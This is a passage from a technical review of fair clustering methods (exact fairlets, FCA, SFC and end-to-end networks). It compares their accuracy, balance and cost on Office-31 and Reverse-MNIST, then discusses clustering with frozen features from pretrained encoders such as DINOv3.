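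A test with equal groups avoids this complication. Kim and colleagues took 795 pictures from each of the two sources in Office-31, with the same number of each kind of object from both, and compared exact fairlets with FCA on the same features.

| | Exact fairlets | FCA |
|---|---|---|
| Average matching cost | 0.211 | 0.241 |
| Partners showing the same kind of object | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| K-means cost | 0.278 | 0.269 |
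| Accuracy | 65.8% | 69.3% |

FCA matched partners that were farther apart and produced better clusters, but it lowered the k-means objective by only 3%. Schmidt and colleagues also found only small reductions compared with exact 1:1 fairlets. Exact fairlets are therefore a reasonable choice for equal groups, although FCA's 3.5 points of extra accuracy may be worth a few more rounds of matching.

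### Frozen features against end-to-end training

On complete image datasets, FCA with a frozen autoencoder performed almost as well as the mutual-information network of Zeng and colleagues, the best end-to-end method in the comparison.

| Method | Reverse-MNIST accuracy | NMI | Balance | Office-31 accuracy | NMI | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFC, frozen features | 51.3% | 49.1% | 1.000 | 61.6% | 61.2% | 0.267 |
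| FCA, frozen features | 89.0% | 79.0% | 1.000 | 67.6% | 70.5% | 0.270 |
| Zeng and colleagues, end to end | 88.4% | 86.4% | 0.995 | 70.0% | 71.2% | 0.226 |

On Reverse-MNIST, the 0.6-point difference in accuracy is too small to show that either method is better. The end-to-end network had a clearly higher NMI, which suggests that its mistakes were more systematic, such as confusing one digit with another, while FCA's were more scattered. Matching would produce scattered mistakes, because every pair with two different digits puts at least one image in the wrong cluster. On Office-31, the end-to-end network was 2.4 points more accurate, but its balance was 0.226 out of a possible 0.282, compared with FCA's 0.270.

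With autoencoder features, FCA reached 89% accuracy and k-means only 41%. If every k-means cluster contains only originals or only inverted copies, accuracy can't exceed 50%, because each cluster holds at most 6,000 of the 12,000 images of its digit. So the features may distinguish the digits quite well, and k-means may have scored low because they also separate the two groups.

Exact matching can cope with such a separation. Suppose the features of an inverted copy are those of an ordinary digit plus a fixed shift $v$. If $a_i$ are the features of the originals and $b_j+v$ those of the copies, the cost of a matching $\sigma$ is

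$$\sum_i\lVert a_i-b_{\sigma(i)}-v\rVert^2=\sum_i\lVert a_i-b_{\sigma(i)}\rVert^2-2v\cdot\Big(\sum_i a_i-\sum_j b_j\Big)+n_0\lVert v\rVert^2.$$

The last two terms are the same for every matching, so the optimal matching is the same as it would be without the shift, however large $v$ is. This is not true of SFC's grid, and a large shift makes its fairlets nearly random. Real autoencoders won't produce an exactly constant shift, but an approximately constant one could explain much of the gap between SFC and FCA on Reverse-MNIST. The limit of $(1+p)/2$ also shows that at least 78% of FCA's pairs joined images of the same digit.

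This comparison is limited because it covers only two datasets, and the SFC and FCA results on Reverse-MNIST probably come from different autoencoders. Also, on Office-31, Zeng and colleagues gave the end-to-end method features from ResNet50, an existing image network, instead of raw pictures. Their method therefore also relied on a frozen encoder and trained only the later layers.

### Features from large pretrained models

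Today's encoders are far stronger than a small autoencoder. Models such as DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from large numbers of images without labels, and researchers can reuse their features without further training. According to *Label-efficient underwater image classification with logistic regression on frozen foundation model embeddings* (2026), such models have shifted attention from training features to reusing them.

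Clustering quality depends heavily on the encoder. *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* (2026) compared several encoders on pictures of birds and mammals, using V-measure, which is 1 if each cluster contains a single species and each species stays in a single cluster. The results below use the same clustering method for all three encoders.

| Encoder | Birds | Mammals |
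|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.960 | 0.949 |
| DINOv2 | 0.900 | 0.848 |
| CLIP | 0.706 | 0.658 |

Before clustering, the benchmark reduced the features to a few dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. The same step might help SFC, whose grid works best in low dimensions. But UMAP changes the distances between points, so SFC's cost guarantee would apply only to the reduced features.

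These results weaken the case for training an encoder and clusters jointly from scratch, at least for ordinary photographs. If frozen features already separate the classes almost perfectly, joint training can improve little, and it loses the exact balance and cost guarantee that fairlets provide. The case for joint training is stronger when the data differ from what the encoder was trained on. *Exploring a Principled Framework for Deep Subspace Clustering* (2025) trained a further model on CLIP features of handwritten digits, clothing images and flowers, and got better clusters than spectral clustering of the same features. Researchers also continue to train encoders jointly for fairness, as Karra and colleagues did in 2026.

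None of this work on pretrained features measured balance, and no published study appears to have run fairlets or FCA on DINOv3 features. High accuracy doesn't ensure that the points in each fairlet will be close together. If one protected group appears mostly in studio portraits and another mostly in snapshots, a strong encoder may represent that difference clearly. A constant shift between the groups would do little harm to exact matching, but if the difference varies from class to class, the matching may pair points from different classes. Before relying on frozen features, a user could label a small sample and check how often matched points share a class.
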